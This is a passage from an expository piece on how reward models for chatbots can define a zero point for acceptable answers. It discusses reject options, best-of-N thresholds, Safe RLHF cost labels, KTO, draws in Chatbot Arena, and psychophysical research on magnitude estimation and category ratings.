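Rejections determine the overall level of the scores through the training updates. After an ordinary comparison, training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so the changes sum to zero, which is no longer true with a reject option. Each score then changes by the difference between the rater's choice (1 if they chose that output, 0 if not) and the probability the model gave that choice. In the example, those probabilities are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, so choosing A raises A's score by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.2. Choosing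 neither lowers A's score by 0.5 and B's by 0.2. The scores settle where the upward and downward changes balance.

This separates the two requests from the earlier table, which ordinary comparisons couldn't tell apart. The true scores, measured from the border of acceptability at −1, are 3, 2 and 1 for the first request and −2, −3 and −4 for the second. Raters who saw the best and middle answers would reject both 3.5% of the time for the first request and 84% for the second.

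The border can vary by request. Rho and Lee expect raters to be stricter about factual questions than creative ones, where small errors matter less. Their score measures each answer against whatever standard raters apply to that request, without estimating the standard separately. A history answer and a poem that both score 0.5 are therefore equally likely to be accepted, but one may be better than the other.

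The meaning of zero also depends on what raters think will happen if they reject everything. If the user would get no reply, a mediocre answer may deserve to pass. If a human expert would take over, as in Rho and Lee's example of a customer-service chatbot, the answer has to be better than waiting for the expert. The instructions to raters have to specify what happens after a rejection, because the formula works equally well for either zero.

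### The least bad of 32

Rho and Lee mainly use the new zero in best-of-N sampling, where a chatbot writes N answers and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With an ordinary reward model, the system keeps an answer even if all N are bad. Generating more answers can make this worse on a hard request. If a reward model wrongly scores 5% of bad answers above zero, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 32 bad answers scores above zero is 81%.

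The extra attempts help if good answers also turn up among the 32. Rho and Lee define a false acceptance as an answer that the reward model scores above zero although its true score is below zero. They argue that false acceptances rise with N when acceptable answers are rare enough.

They tested this on film reviews, using a computer program in place of human raters. They trained a small language model (270 million parameters) to continue positive reviews, then gave it the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and had it write two continuations of each. An existing sentiment-detection program estimated the probability that each continuation was positive, and Rho and Lee converted this to a score between −1 and 1. Rejection scored 0. They added random errors to all three scores and recorded the option with the highest result as the simulated rater's choice. They trained their reward model on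 10,000 of these choices.

The simulated raters' errors were large compared with the range of scores, so even a perfectly positive review, with a score of 1, would have won against rejection only 73% of the time. The reward model therefore had to learn the border from noisy choices, much as it would with people.

As N rose from 1 to 32, the average true score of the selected reviews increased, but false acceptances rose from 104 to 210. At N = 32, the best-scoring review was truly unacceptable in 387 cases, and the reward model accepted it in 210 of them. (Rho and Lee report 1,000 test requests, but the outcomes in their results add up to 2,000.) A zero point in the data was not enough to make zero a safe threshold.

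Their remedy is to raise the threshold as N grows. They generated 150 reviews for each of 500 requests and used a statistical test to identify hard requests, where fewer than 5% of reviews would score above zero. In practice, a request qualified only if at most one of its 150 reviews scored above zero. They pooled the scores from the hard requests and calculated the share below zero. They then set the threshold for N reviews so that the best of N would fall below it with that same probability. For example, if 99% of single reviews from hard requests score below zero, the threshold for 32 reviews is the level that 99.97% of single reviews fall below, because 0.9997 to the 32nd power is about 0.99. The resulting thresholds are 0.260 for 4 reviews, 0.599 for 16 and 0.748 for 32.

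The system then wrote 16 reviews and released the best one if that review scored above 0.599. Otherwise it wrote 16 more and released the best of all 32 if that review scored above 0.748. If neither round produced a high enough score, the system could withhold all the reviews.

| | Best of 32, threshold 0 | Two rounds of 16, raised thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable reviews passed | 1,539 | 1,053 |
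| Unacceptable reviews passed | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable reviews withheld | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable reviews withheld | 177 | 336 |

False acceptances fell by 70%, and the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. But the share of acceptable reviews that passed fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. The system withheld 474 more acceptable reviews to block 147 more unacceptable ones, about three for each. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a chatbot that gives medical information and can refer people to a doctor, but not for one that writes limericks.

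Rho and Lee also tried the same two rounds with the threshold left at zero, so the system could stop as soon as it rated something acceptable. This cut the average time from 7.98 seconds to 6.16, but 225 unacceptable reviews passed.

The comparison is weaker evidence for the reject option than the 70% suggests. Both columns of the table use the same reward model, trained on the same choices, so the improvement comes from raising the threshold. Rho and Lee didn't test an ordinary reward model with a threshold tuned on a few hundred labeled reviews, which a developer might otherwise try. They also didn't check the reward model's scores against the true ones during calibration. They identified hard requests and set thresholds from the reward model's own scores, so an error in the zero point would carry over into the thresholds.

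A more basic limitation is that Rho and Lee built the zero into the simulation. Rejection always scored 0, the point where the sentiment program gave a review even odds of being positive. This border was the same for every request, and the simulated errors followed the distribution the model assumes. The experiment shows that a reward model can recover a border of acceptability from noisy choices if one exists, but not that people apply one consistently. Consistency matters more with a reject option, because a rater's strictness no longer cancels out as it does when the rater only compares two answers.

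### How the zero can move

Developers often rebalance training data so that no outcome is much rarer than the others. With a reject option, this moves the zero point. In the earlier example, 50% of raters chose A, 20% chose B and 30% chose neither. If the developer discards half of the rejections, the remaining choices are in the ratio 50 to 20 to 15. A now scores log(50/15), or 1.20, and B scores log(20/15), or 0.29. Both scores have risen by 0.69, the logarithm of 2, and B now counts as acceptable even though the raters' judgments haven't changed.

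Rho and Lee warn against such rebalancing for this reason. Their formula gives the size of the shift, so a developer who recorded how many rejections were discarded can subtract it. Discarding all the rejections, as HelpSteer2-Preference did with pairs that raters marked as having no valid answer, leaves only ordinary comparisons and no zero. Rho and Lee suggest that a chatbot needs better training if raters reject most pairs, and that ordinary comparisons may be sufficient if raters almost never reject a pair.

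Similar answers cause a subtler problem. If an answer scores exactly 0, the formula predicts that a rater will reject it half the time, 1/(1 + 1), when it is shown alone. When it is shown next to an identical copy, the formula predicts that the rater will reject both only a third of the time, 1/(1 + 1 + 1). But a rater who finds an answer unacceptable has no reason to accept it because it appears twice. The formula makes this mistake because it assumes that the errors are independent, which gives the copy a separate chance of being accepted.

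In his 1952 lecture, Thurstone described an election that works the way the ratings probably would. Three candidates are equally popular on average, but voters either love or hate one of them and feel little either way about the other two. The divisive candidate gets half the votes, and the other two get a quarter each because the voters who hate him split evenly between them. Rejection could attract votes in the same way as the divisive candidate if raters differ greatly in strictness but see little difference between the answers. Half of the raters would then reject every answer, however many similar answers the developer added.

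Fitting the formula to such data would misplace the border. If half the raters reject both answers and a quarter choose each one, both answers would score log(25/50), or −0.69, even though half the raters would accept either one alone. Rho and Lee call independence a tolerable approximation for their purposes but say that tasks with correlated alternatives would need a richer model. A chatbot's two answers to the same request are often close to paraphrases, so the problem is probably common.

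A rater's choice of A over B also doesn't directly show whether B was acceptable. The 40% acceptance rate for B in the earlier example is a prediction that assumes independence, so it is only as reliable as that assumption. A developer can avoid both problems by asking raters about each answer separately.

### Good and bad labels on single answers

The clearest early example comes from *Safe RLHF*, which Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2023. They trained two networks, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. To train the cost model, raters compared two answers to say which was more harmful, and they also labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The cost model gives each answer a cost, C, and its training maximizes

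log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) + log σ(s₁C₁) + log σ(s₂C₂)

where σ is the logistic function that turns a score into a probability, C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two answers, and s is +1 for an answer that raters labeled unsafe and −1 for one they labeled safe.

The first term is the Bradley–Terry model, which doesn't change when a constant is added to both costs. The other two terms determine that constant. Suppose raters labeled both answers safe, and the model gives them costs of 2 and 1. The first term predicts that raters would call the first answer more harmful 73% of the time, which may be correct, but the model gives the two safe labels probabilities of only 12% and 27%. Subtracting 4 from both costs, to get −2 and −3, keeps the comparison at 73% and raises the probabilities of the safe labels to 88% and 95%.

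Dai and colleagues interpret the extra terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. This is close to the reject option, except that each answer is compared with the imaginary one separately, so two identical answers would get the same label.

Combining labels with comparisons requires both to share a unit. The formula assumes that a cost difference of 1 makes raters equally consistent whether they are comparing two answers or deciding which side of the border a single answer is on. If raters find comparisons much easier than labels, the costs will be a compromise between the two kinds of judgment. The zero would be less affected than the distances from it, because a change of unit stretches the costs but doesn't turn a positive cost into a negative one.

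Safe RLHF needed a fixed zero because it trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost at or below a limit, and that limit would be meaningless without one. Training increased the penalty for harm when the average was too high and relaxed it when the average was low enough. But a limit on the average doesn't make each answer safe. Three answers with costs of −3 and one with a cost of 8 have an average of −0.25, which is below zero. The zero also concerned only harm, so a harmless but useless answer would pass.

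In 2025 *Safe RLHF-V* extended the method to models that also take images, again using separate reward and cost models. Rho and Lee's score, also from 2025, has a pass/fail threshold for an answer's overall quality, so in principle a useless answer fails as well as a harmful one.

Another method from this period, KTO, uses only labels on single answers. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* and named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Like DPO, it trains the chatbot without a separate reward model. Each answer is labeled "desirable" or "undesirable", and training makes the chatbot more likely to give desirable answers and less likely to give undesirable ones. Whether these labels supply a zero point depends on where they came from and how training uses them.

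Developers often turn ordinary comparisons into labels by calling the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. Rho and Lee object that the winner is only known to be better than the alternative. If a rater had to choose between 1658 and 1848 as the year the Thirty Years' War ended, 1658 would be labeled desirable for being closer, even though the correct answer is 1648. Relabeling comparisons adds no information, and the zero point it appears to create is false.

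Labels from a thumbs-up button contain information about acceptability, but KTO doesn't preserve it as a score. Like DPO, KTO measures an answer by how much more often the trained chatbot gives it than the starting model did. It compares this with a reference point, the average distance the chatbot has moved from the starting model. This distance is never negative, and ordinary training uses it as a penalty. Desirable answers should end up above the reference point and undesirable ones below it.

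Training can't always raise every desirable answer above the reference point. Suppose a chatbot has only three possible answers to a request, and every rater labels all three desirable. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so the chatbot can't give all of them more often than before. At least one has to stay at or below the reference point, even though it is acceptable. A developer who wants to know whether an answer is acceptable would do better to train a separate network to predict the labels.

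Weighting the labels can also move KTO's border, for much the same reason that rebalancing moves Rho and Lee's zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the rarer label more weight so that both kinds have roughly equal influence. Suppose that 90% of the labels are desirable and each undesirable label counts nine times as much. KTO then pushes an answer up only if more than 90% of raters call it desirable. With equal weights, just over half would be enough. The weighting may produce a better chatbot, but it makes the border depend on the mix of labels in the dataset.

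### Why a tie doesn't mean that both answers are good

Some comparison data already includes a third choice, the tie. Users may choose it because both answers satisfy them or because both are wrong, so a tie doesn't show that either answer is good. In a statistical model, a tie indicates only that the two answers' scores are close, not how high they are.

Draws are too common to ignore. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three collections of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two anonymous models and pick the better answer or declare a draw. The largest collection had 106,000 comparisons of 55 models. In each collection, between 30% and 40% of the comparisons were draws.

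Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as evidence that two players are about equally strong, so they lower the higher rating and raise the lower one. Tang and colleagues had four rating systems predict each result before updating on it, then repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws. Predictions improved by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. The accuracy of the Elo system rose from 42.8% to 45.1% on comparisons involving images. Ignoring the same number of results at random brought no such improvement. The improvements are small, but if draws showed that two models were equally good, ignoring draws should have made predictions worse.

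Draws seem to depend more on the request than on the gap between the two models' ratings. The researchers had the language model GPT-4.1 score 3,000 requests for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest requests and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The rating gap hardly mattered, except that draws were slightly rarer among the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps.

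On very easy requests, a draw may well mean that both answers were right, since almost any model can name the capital of France. But that inference depends on the request being easy, so it would be risky to apply it to a hard one. The study treated all draws as one outcome, so it doesn't show how many were between two good answers and how many between two bad ones. Chatbot Arena's separate "both are bad" vote can record that distinction. To get a zero point from a tie, someone has to also ask the user whether either answer was good enough.

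## Can people put a number on how good something is?

Labels on single answers show which ones are good enough, and comparisons show how far apart answers are. Asking raters for a number might show both. If they could truthfully report that one answer is three times as good as another, their numbers would form a ratio scale, with comparable differences and a zero that isn't arbitrary. Stevens, who devised the classification of scales, argued in the 1950s that people can judge such ratios for loudness, brightness and many other sensations.

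Thurstone had dismissed direct judgments because one person might call something "excellent" that another would call "not bad". Stevens's method avoids part of this problem by using only the ratios between one person's numbers. If one listener calls two tones 5 and 10 and another calls them 50 and 100, both have reported that the second tone is twice as loud.

### How magnitude estimation works

*Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (Stevens, 1958) describes two versions of a method called magnitude estimation. In one, the experimenter plays a tone and gives it a number, such as 10. The listener then gives other tones numbers in proportion to their loudness, so a tone that seems twice as loud gets 20. In the other, the experimenter plays the tones in irregular order and lets listeners choose their own starting number. Stevens thought that restricting people's answers often introduced bias.

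Averaging is harder when raters choose their own numbers. Suppose one rater scores answer A as 2 and answer B as 4, and another scores them as 100 and 50. The first thinks B is twice as good as A and the second thinks it is half as good, so their opinions should cancel. But the ordinary averages are 51 for A and 27 for B, because the second rater uses bigger numbers. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. It is 14.1 for both answers. Stevens also recommended the median, because a few people give numbers far from everyone else's.

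### The power law

When Stevens compared people's numbers with physical measurements, he found that multiplying a stimulus by a given factor always multiplied the sensation by some other factor. The formula is

sensation = k × (stimulus)ⁿ

where k depends on the units and the exponent n depends on the kind of sensation. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the stimulus multiplies the sensation by 2 to the power of 0.5, or 1.41. Doubling it again brings the total to 2, so a light has to be four times as strong to look twice as bright. Stevens's laboratory reported these exponents, among others:

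| Sensation | Exponent | Effect of doubling the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a broad target | 0.33 | 1.26 times as strong |
| Brightness of a point of light | 0.50 | 1.41 times |
| Length of a line | 1.00 | 2 times |
| Heaviness | 1.45 | 2.7 times |
| Electric shock | 3.50 | 11.3 times |

An exponent also depends on which physical quantity the experimenter measures. The exponent for loudness is about 0.3 for sound energy and about 0.6 for sound pressure, because energy rises with the square of pressure. Nobody has a physical measure of how good a chatbot's answer is, so there is no exponent to find. Only Stevens's claim that people's numbers are proportional to what they experience could carry over to judging chatbot answers.

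The power law doesn't establish that claim, because people's sense of numbers may be distorted, as the psychologist Fred Attneave proposed in 1962. If everyone reported the square of what they felt, a sensation that grew with an exponent of 0.25 would appear to have an exponent of 0.5, and the data would still follow a power law.

Stevens had evidence that did not involve numbers. In one experiment, people saw two lights and adjusted two sounds until the ratio of loudnesses matched the ratio of brightnesses. They set the sounds to roughly the same physical ratio as the lights, as expected if both exponents were about 0.3. But *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1980) explains that Attneave's theory predicts the same result. A distortion that doubled every exponent would leave the ratio between any two exponents unchanged.

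### Why ratings and estimates disagree

In a 1957 paper, Stevens and Eugene Galanter compared magnitude estimation with category rating across a dozen kinds of perception. In category rating, people sort stimuli into a fixed set of classes, such as 1 to 7, and try to space the classes equally. If both methods measured the same thing on an equally spaced scale, plotting one set of results against the other would give a straight line.

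*On the psychophysical law* (Stevens, 1957) reports that category ratings rose quickly at the low end and then flattened out when people judged how much there was of something, such as length, area, number, duration, heaviness, lightness, brightness or loudness. The ratings followed a more or less straight line for position, inclination, proportion and pitch, which concern where something is or what kind of thing it is.

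The gap can be large. Marks (1974), in *On scales of sensation*, collected published exponents for loudness. The median was 0.54 when people judged ratios or magnitudes, and 0.27 when they judged intervals, including by category rating. With those exponents, a tone judged four times as loud as another would be only twice as high on the interval scale.

Stevens blamed the category ratings. People can tell faint tones apart more easily than loud ones, so he thought they used narrow categories at the bottom of the scale and wide ones at the top. He measured loudness in sones, a unit based on ratio judgments. Listeners would confuse tones of 100 and 101 more often than tones of 1 and 1.5, although the first pair is further apart in sones. If he was right, loudness violates the equal-spread assumption that the simplest form of Thurstone's method makes.

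Attneave thought that category ratings had equal intervals and that the curve came from the magnitude estimates, because people's sense of numbers is distorted. Marks thought that both methods could be valid, but that one measured the strength of a sensation and the other the dissimilarity between two sensations. In his example, a listener rates the loudness of three sounds as 1, 2 and 3, but says the two steps are unequal because the second sound seems more like the third than like the first.

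It isn't obvious which of these accounts would apply to AI outputs, but the choice matters. Suppose raters give three answers 10, 20 and 40 by magnitude estimation, and 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. Replacing the middle answer with the best one is twice as large an improvement as replacing the worst with the middle one by the estimates, but an equal one by the ratings. A developer who could make only one of these improvements would have a reason to prefer the first under magnitude estimation but not under the ratings, even though both methods produce the same ranking.

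### How the range of stimuli affects the numbers

Exponents also vary within magnitude estimation. Marks notes that they can differ by a factor of two between people in the same experiment, and that a narrower range of stimuli usually gives a larger exponent.

E. C. Poulton, a psychologist at Cambridge, thought the range of stimuli in each experiment might explain much of the variation in Stevens's list of exponents. His 1967 paper, *Population norms of top sensory magnitudes and S. S. Stevens' exponents*, compared 21 of the exponents with those ranges. The rank correlation was −0.60, so experiments with wider ranges tended to produce smaller exponents. Poulton squared this figure to conclude that range explained 36% of the variation, although squaring a rank correlation gives only a rough idea of the share.

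This pattern may arise simply because people spread a similar range of numbers over whatever the experimenter showed them. At one extreme of the list, the strongest electric shock was 3 times the weakest, so an exponent of 3.5 gives a 47-fold range of sensation. At the other, the brightest light was a million times as intense as the dimmest, so an exponent of 0.33 gives a 95-fold range. The ranges of stimuli differ by a factor of more than 300,000, but the ranges of sensation differ only by a factor of about two.

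In 1971, Robert Teghtsoonian offered an explanation more favorable to Stevens. The eye can handle an enormous range of light, whereas a modest increase in current makes a barely noticeable shock painful. If each sense converts its whole working range into about the same range of sensation, senses with wide ranges should have small exponents, and experimenters who covered most of each range would have found the pattern that Poulton did. This may well explain many of the differences between senses, but it can't explain why the exponent for a single sense changes when the experimenter narrows the range of stimuli, since the sense itself stays the same.

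Poulton also asked 305 adults, without presenting any stimuli, to write down a number for the greatest sensation they could experience. Separate groups judged eight sensations, including the most severe shock, the brightest light and the strongest smell of coffee. Their median numbers barely correlated with Stevens's exponents (0.15). Loudness and brightness had the second and third highest medians, although their exponents were among the smallest. But an exponent describes only how fast a sensation grows, while the greatest sensation a person can have also depends on how strong the stimulus can get. Poulton acknowledged that this could explain the poor match, and there was no way to check, because nobody can say whether the strongest light is a bigger stimulus than the strongest smell.

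Still, the numbers people wrote in that test had some meaning. Electric shock had the highest median. When another group compared extremes directly, 24 people expected the most severe shock to be more intense than the brightest light, and 4 expected the opposite. Individual answers were much less reliable. One person rated the greatest possible cold as infinity, and another gave the brightest light a 1 followed by a hundred zeros.

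If raters of AI outputs stretch their numbers in the same way, the meaning of "three times as good" will depend on whether a batch runs from nonsense to brilliant answers or contains only competent ones. Replacing the weakest chatbot in a study could then change the apparent gap between the others.

### Do people judge ratios or differences?

A more serious objection is that people may not judge ratios at all. In 1961 the psychologist Warren Torgerson suggested that people have only one way to compare two stimuli, and that they use it whether an experimenter asks for the ratio or the difference.

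Birnbaum explains how to test whether people judge both ratios and differences. The ratio of 4 to 1 is greater than the ratio of 7 to 3, but the difference between 4 and 1 is smaller than the difference between 7 and 3. Someone who judged both would put some pairs in a different order for each task. The experiment has to vary both members of the pair, because ratios and differences always give the same order when every stimulus is compared with the same standard. Many earlier experiments used a single standard, so they couldn't settle the question.

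Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978), in *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison*, ran the test on a quality with no physical measure, the likeableness of people described by single adjectives. Seven adjectives, from "cruel" to "sincere", each appeared with four others, from "mean" to "honest", making 28 pairs. Twenty-three students rated the difference in likeableness on a nine-point scale. They also judged the ratio, with 100 meaning equally likeable and 200 meaning twice as likeable. The two tasks put the pairs in almost the same order. One weakness is that the students saw seven example ratios, each double the last, from one-eighth to eight times, and could have treated these as the steps of a seven-point rating scale.

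The same thing happens even with numbers, which people know how to divide. Rose and Birnbaum (1975), in *Judgments of differences and ratios of numerals*, showed people two written numbers and asked them to divide a line to represent either the ratio or the difference between the numbers. The responses for the two tasks were nearly identical.

Birnbaum later reanalyzed nine experiments on various subjects to compare the one-operation theory with a two-operation theory, in which people judge real ratios and differences but report ratios with a distortion like the one Attneave proposed. The logarithms of people's average "ratios" should rise with their average "differences" in a straight line if they use one operation, and in a curve if they use two. The results were closer to the straight line in all nine experiments. The test can't exclude every two-operation theory, because the predicted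 curve gets straighter as the assumed distortion gets larger. Birnbaum used a distortion of the size that supporters of the two-operation theory had estimated.

Even if people use only one operation to compare sensations, it could be division rather than subtraction. Stevens argued in 1971 that people can't compute differences between sensations and that category ratings are biased. If people order pairs the same way whether they are asked for ratios or differences, that is compatible with division, because taking logarithms turns ratios into differences. Torgerson thought that choosing between subtraction and division as the description was "a decision, not a discovery".

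Birnbaum and his colleagues tested ratio judgments by asking about geography. "How many times as far east is Philadelphia as Denver?" has no answer until someone chooses a place where east begins. People answered such questions anyway, and a ratio model fitted their answers well. But the mental map it implied was distorted, and the distortion changed when people judged how far west the cities were. A model in which people subtract positions and then turn the difference into a ratio-like number gave a single map for both kinds of judgment, and that map resembled the real one. Apparently, people who are asked for a ratio will give one even when the scale has no zero.

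Hagerty and Birnbaum found further evidence by giving students a task that does make sense without a zero. The students judged how many times as large one gap in likeableness was as another, for example the gap between "sincere" and "mean" compared with the gap between "truthful" and "phony". Their answers behaved like real ratios of differences. A single set of positions for the adjectives, combined by subtraction, could account for this task and five others, whereas a theory based on ratios of likeableness could not.

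The evidence on heaviness is less consistent. Stanley Rule, Dwight Curtis and a colleague reported in 1981 that judged ratios and differences of heaviness had two distinct orders, which Stevens's critics had said should happen if people could judge both. Mellers, Davis and Birnbaum (1984), in *Weight of Evidence Supports One Operation for "Ratios" and "Differences" of Heaviness*, used the same weights and procedure but varied the experimental design, and concluded that people use one operation for both. Masin and Brancaccio (2017), in *Judgments of differences and ratios of subjective heaviness*, found that the pattern of judgments depended on whether people lifted the weights with one hand or two. The one-operation theory fits most of the data, but details of the task can affect the results.

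This suggests asking raters of AI outputs to compare improvements: "How many times as large is the improvement from A to B as the one from C to D?" Their answers could provide a shared unit, as willingness to pay does, but not a zero point.

### Is twice three times the same as six times?

For decades, supporters of magnitude estimation mostly checked whether it gave repeatable results. In 1996 the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens worked out which patterns people's judgments would have to follow for their ratios to mean what Stevens assumed. One pattern, commutativity, requires that making a tone twice as loud and then making the result three times as loud gives the same loudness as tripling first and then doubling. Another, multiplicativity, requires that both orders give the same loudness as making the original tone six times as loud.

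Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) tested both conditions on ten people, including themselves. Listeners heard a half-second tone alternating with another tone, which they turned up or down until it seemed the requested number of times as loud as the first. They usually started from tones of 40 or 55 decibels and made each kind of adjustment 15 times.

The order in which listeners doubled and tripled loudness made no detectable difference in 17 of 19 tests. But 16 of those 17 failed multiplicativity, which requires doubling and then tripling to give the same result as a direct request for six times the loudness. Starting from 40 decibels, one typical listener reached 86.5 by doubling and then tripling, 86.9 by tripling and then doubling, and 81.9 with the direct request.

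For most listeners the two-step route overshot by about 5 decibels, roughly five times the smallest noticeable difference. It even exceeded the level they chose for seven times as loud by 3.5 to 4 decibels. The extra adjustment did not seem to be the cause, because when two of the listeners matched the original tone and then made the match six times as loud, the result was about the same as with a single sixfold adjustment. In a parallel study of brightness by M. Peißner, commutativity held for 8 of 11 people, but multiplicativity failed for 9 of the 10 tested on it.

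Narens's theory allows for this outcome. In the theory, when a person makes a tone "p times" as loud, a function f converts the spoken number p into the actual ratio, f(p). Ellermeier and Faulhammer's results mean that f(2) × f(3) is greater than f(6). At least for this task, then, f can't be the power function that Attneave suggested, because 2ⁿ × 3ⁿ always equals 6ⁿ. Narens (2006) distinguishes a strong version of Stevens's assumption, in which "three times" means a ratio of 3, from a weak version, in which it means some consistent ratio. The loudness results contradict the strong version and support the weak one.

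Ellermeier and Faulhammer took commutativity as a sign that a ratio scale of loudness exists in principle, but passing the test doesn't show that people perceive a true zero. Suppose that, as Birnbaum thinks, loudness is only a position on a scale with no natural zero, and that "twice as loud" moves a tone up by 4 steps and "three times as loud" by 6. Doubling and tripling then add 10 steps in either order, so commutativity holds. Taking exponentials turns these positions into a ratio scale, just as it turns Bradley–Terry scores into Bradley's strengths, but the resulting zero is infinitely far down the original scale, so it doesn't correspond to anything the listener judged.

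Because multiplicativity fails, a rater asked for ratios of quality may call answer B twice as good as A and answer C three times as good as B, yet call C only five times as good as A, rather than six. C's score would then depend on which answer the rater compared it with.

### Sentences and search results

Stevens recognized that a psychophysicist who asks about loudness wants to learn about the listener, while the owner of a wool mill wants to learn as much as possible about the wool from a grader's judgment. Raters of AI outputs, like wool graders, are asked to judge so that others can learn about the thing being judged. Researchers have tried magnitude estimation on two tasks much like rating AI outputs.

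Linguists use people's sense of whether a sentence is well formed as evidence for theories of grammar. In *Magnitude Estimation of Linguistic Acceptability* (1996), Ellen Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace recommended measuring that sense with magnitude estimation, in which participants give a reference sentence a number and then score other sentences in proportion to it. People with no training in linguistics used the method consistently, the results were replicated across groups, and the scores revealed finer distinctions than the usual labels.

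None of this shows that the numbers are ratios. Jon Sprouse applied Narens's test to sentences in 2011, and the result was worse than it had been for loudness. He found that commutativity "does not hold for acceptability judgments" (the subtitle of *A Test of the Cognitive Assumptions of Magnitude Estimation*), so even the weak version of Stevens's assumption failed. It's hard to see what a true zero of acceptability would be, since you can usually make a string of words worse by scrambling it further.

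The extra freedom of magnitude estimation didn't seem to produce better data either. Also in 2011, Thomas Weskott and Gisbert Fanselow compared it with a seven-point scale and with yes-or-no judgments, and found it no more informative than the other two. A developer who only wants to detect differences between answers can therefore use an easier task.

Search engines are a more promising case because relevance has a natural zero. A page about tulips, for example, has no relevance to someone who wants a train timetable. In a study published in 2015, Andrew Turpin, Falk Scholer, Stefano Mizzaro and Eddy Maddalena collected more than 50,000 magnitude estimates of how relevant documents were to 18 search topics. On average, documents that expert assessors had placed in higher relevance categories also received higher estimates.

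But the spacing was different. Developers compare search engines by adding up credit for each document's relevance, with more weight for documents near the top of the list. When the researchers set the credit using magnitude estimates instead of the experts' categories, the order of the leading search engines changed substantially. So people's numbers can contain information about how much differences in relevance matter to them. Without an independent measure of that importance, though, such as whether users found what they needed, the change in rankings doesn't show which method was right.

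### Zero quality and acceptable quality

Suppose all these problems had been solved, and a rater gave three answers true ratio-scale scores of 5, 10 and 40. The highest-scoring answer would be eight times as good as the lowest, and zero would mean no quality at all. A developer still couldn't tell which answers to release. With these same scores, the rater might accept anything above 3, so all three would pass, or nothing below 50, so all three would fail.

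Like the zero that Thurstone found for birthday presents, this zero marks the border of acceptability only if any answer better than nothing is acceptable. Otherwise, the developer would have to ask about the border separately, for example by having the rater score an answer that was only just good enough. That score might not apply to other requests, and if raters chose their own numbers, it would apply only to that rater.

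Magnitude estimation also can't represent answers that are worse than nothing. Positive numbers are enough for loudness, because a tone can't be quieter than silence. But an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug is worse than a blank page, and a rater limited to positive numbers can only give it a very small one, as they would a merely useless answer. Zero and negative scores don't work with the geometric mean, the usual way to average these ratings. A single zero makes the mean zero regardless of the other scores, and the geometric mean of 10 and −10 would be the square root of −100, which is not a real number.

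## What does a rating on a fixed scale measure?

Even a rater who can't judge ratios of quality can give a category rating, such as "useless", "poor", "acceptable" or "excellent". Unlike a comparison, a category rating lets the rater call both answers poor, but the label depends on where the rater draws the line between "poor" and "acceptable" as well as on how good the answer seems. Psychologists have worked out how to locate such lines on a scale of quality, and have found that the lines move.

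### Locating the boundaries

The method of successive intervals grew out of Thurstone's work on educational tests. It applies to ratings his assumption that impressions of an item's quality follow a bell curve. Each category covers a range of the quality scale, and raters pick the category that contains their impression. *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models* (Adams and Messick, 1957) sets out the mathematics.

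Write v for the mean of the impressions of an answer, σ for their standard deviation and t for a boundary between two categories. The share of ratings below the boundary is the area under the bell curve to the left of t. A table of the normal curve converts that share into a number of standard deviations, z, and

z = (t − v) / σ

Suppose raters call an answer acceptable or better 84% of the time. The other 16% of ratings fall below the boundary of acceptability, so z is −1 and the answer lies one standard deviation above that boundary. If raters had accepted it half the time, it would lie on the boundary.

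With more than one boundary, the ratings also show how far apart the boundaries are. Here are the shares of ratings below each boundary for two answers:

| Boundary | Answer A | z for A | Answer B | z for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless / poor | 2% | −2 | 16% | −1 |
| Poor / acceptable | 16% | −1 | 31% | −0.5 |
| Acceptable / excellent | 69% | 0.5 | 60% | 0.25 |

If we set A's mean to 0 and use its standard deviation as the unit, the boundaries lie at −2, −1 and 0.5. The z values for B are all half as large, so B also has a mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 2. The two answers are equally good on average, but raters' impressions of B vary twice as much, so they call it acceptable only 69% of the time.

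In this example "poor" is 1 unit wide and "acceptable" is 1.5. The method doesn't assume that categories are equally wide, and in practice they often aren't. *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) reports that on the five-point scale engineers use for speech quality, the end labels "bad" and "excellent" cover a wider range than the labels between them. Averaging ratings from 1 to 5 treats all the steps as equal.

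Adams and Messick show that the scale's origin and unit are still arbitrary, as they are for comparisons. But the boundary of acceptability is now on the same scale as the answers, so a developer can choose it as the zero point, which gives A and B each a score of 1.

Standardizing ratings, a common way of cleaning them up, would discard this zero point. *Scaling of Ratings*, a US Forest Service paper by Brown and Daniel, compares standardizing with other ways of turning ratings into scores, including simple averages and Thurstone's method. Standardizing usually means subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This removes differences in strictness, but a rater who found every answer useless and one who found every answer excellent would both end up with an average of zero.

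Stevens called it "a rope trick" to assume a bell curve and then use it to make the units equal. Adams and Messick replied that the data can contradict the assumption. Some stretching of the scale will always make one answer's ratings fit a bell curve, but the same stretching may not work for a second answer. In the example, the gaps between A's z values are 1 and 1.5, and B's are 0.5 and 0.75, so A's gaps are twice as large both times. If B's second gap had been 1.2, no single set of boundaries would have fitted both answers. The check needs at least three boundaries, so it doesn't work for verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Some assumption about the shape of the curve is necessary, because without one any set of ratings would fit and only the order of the boundaries would be known.

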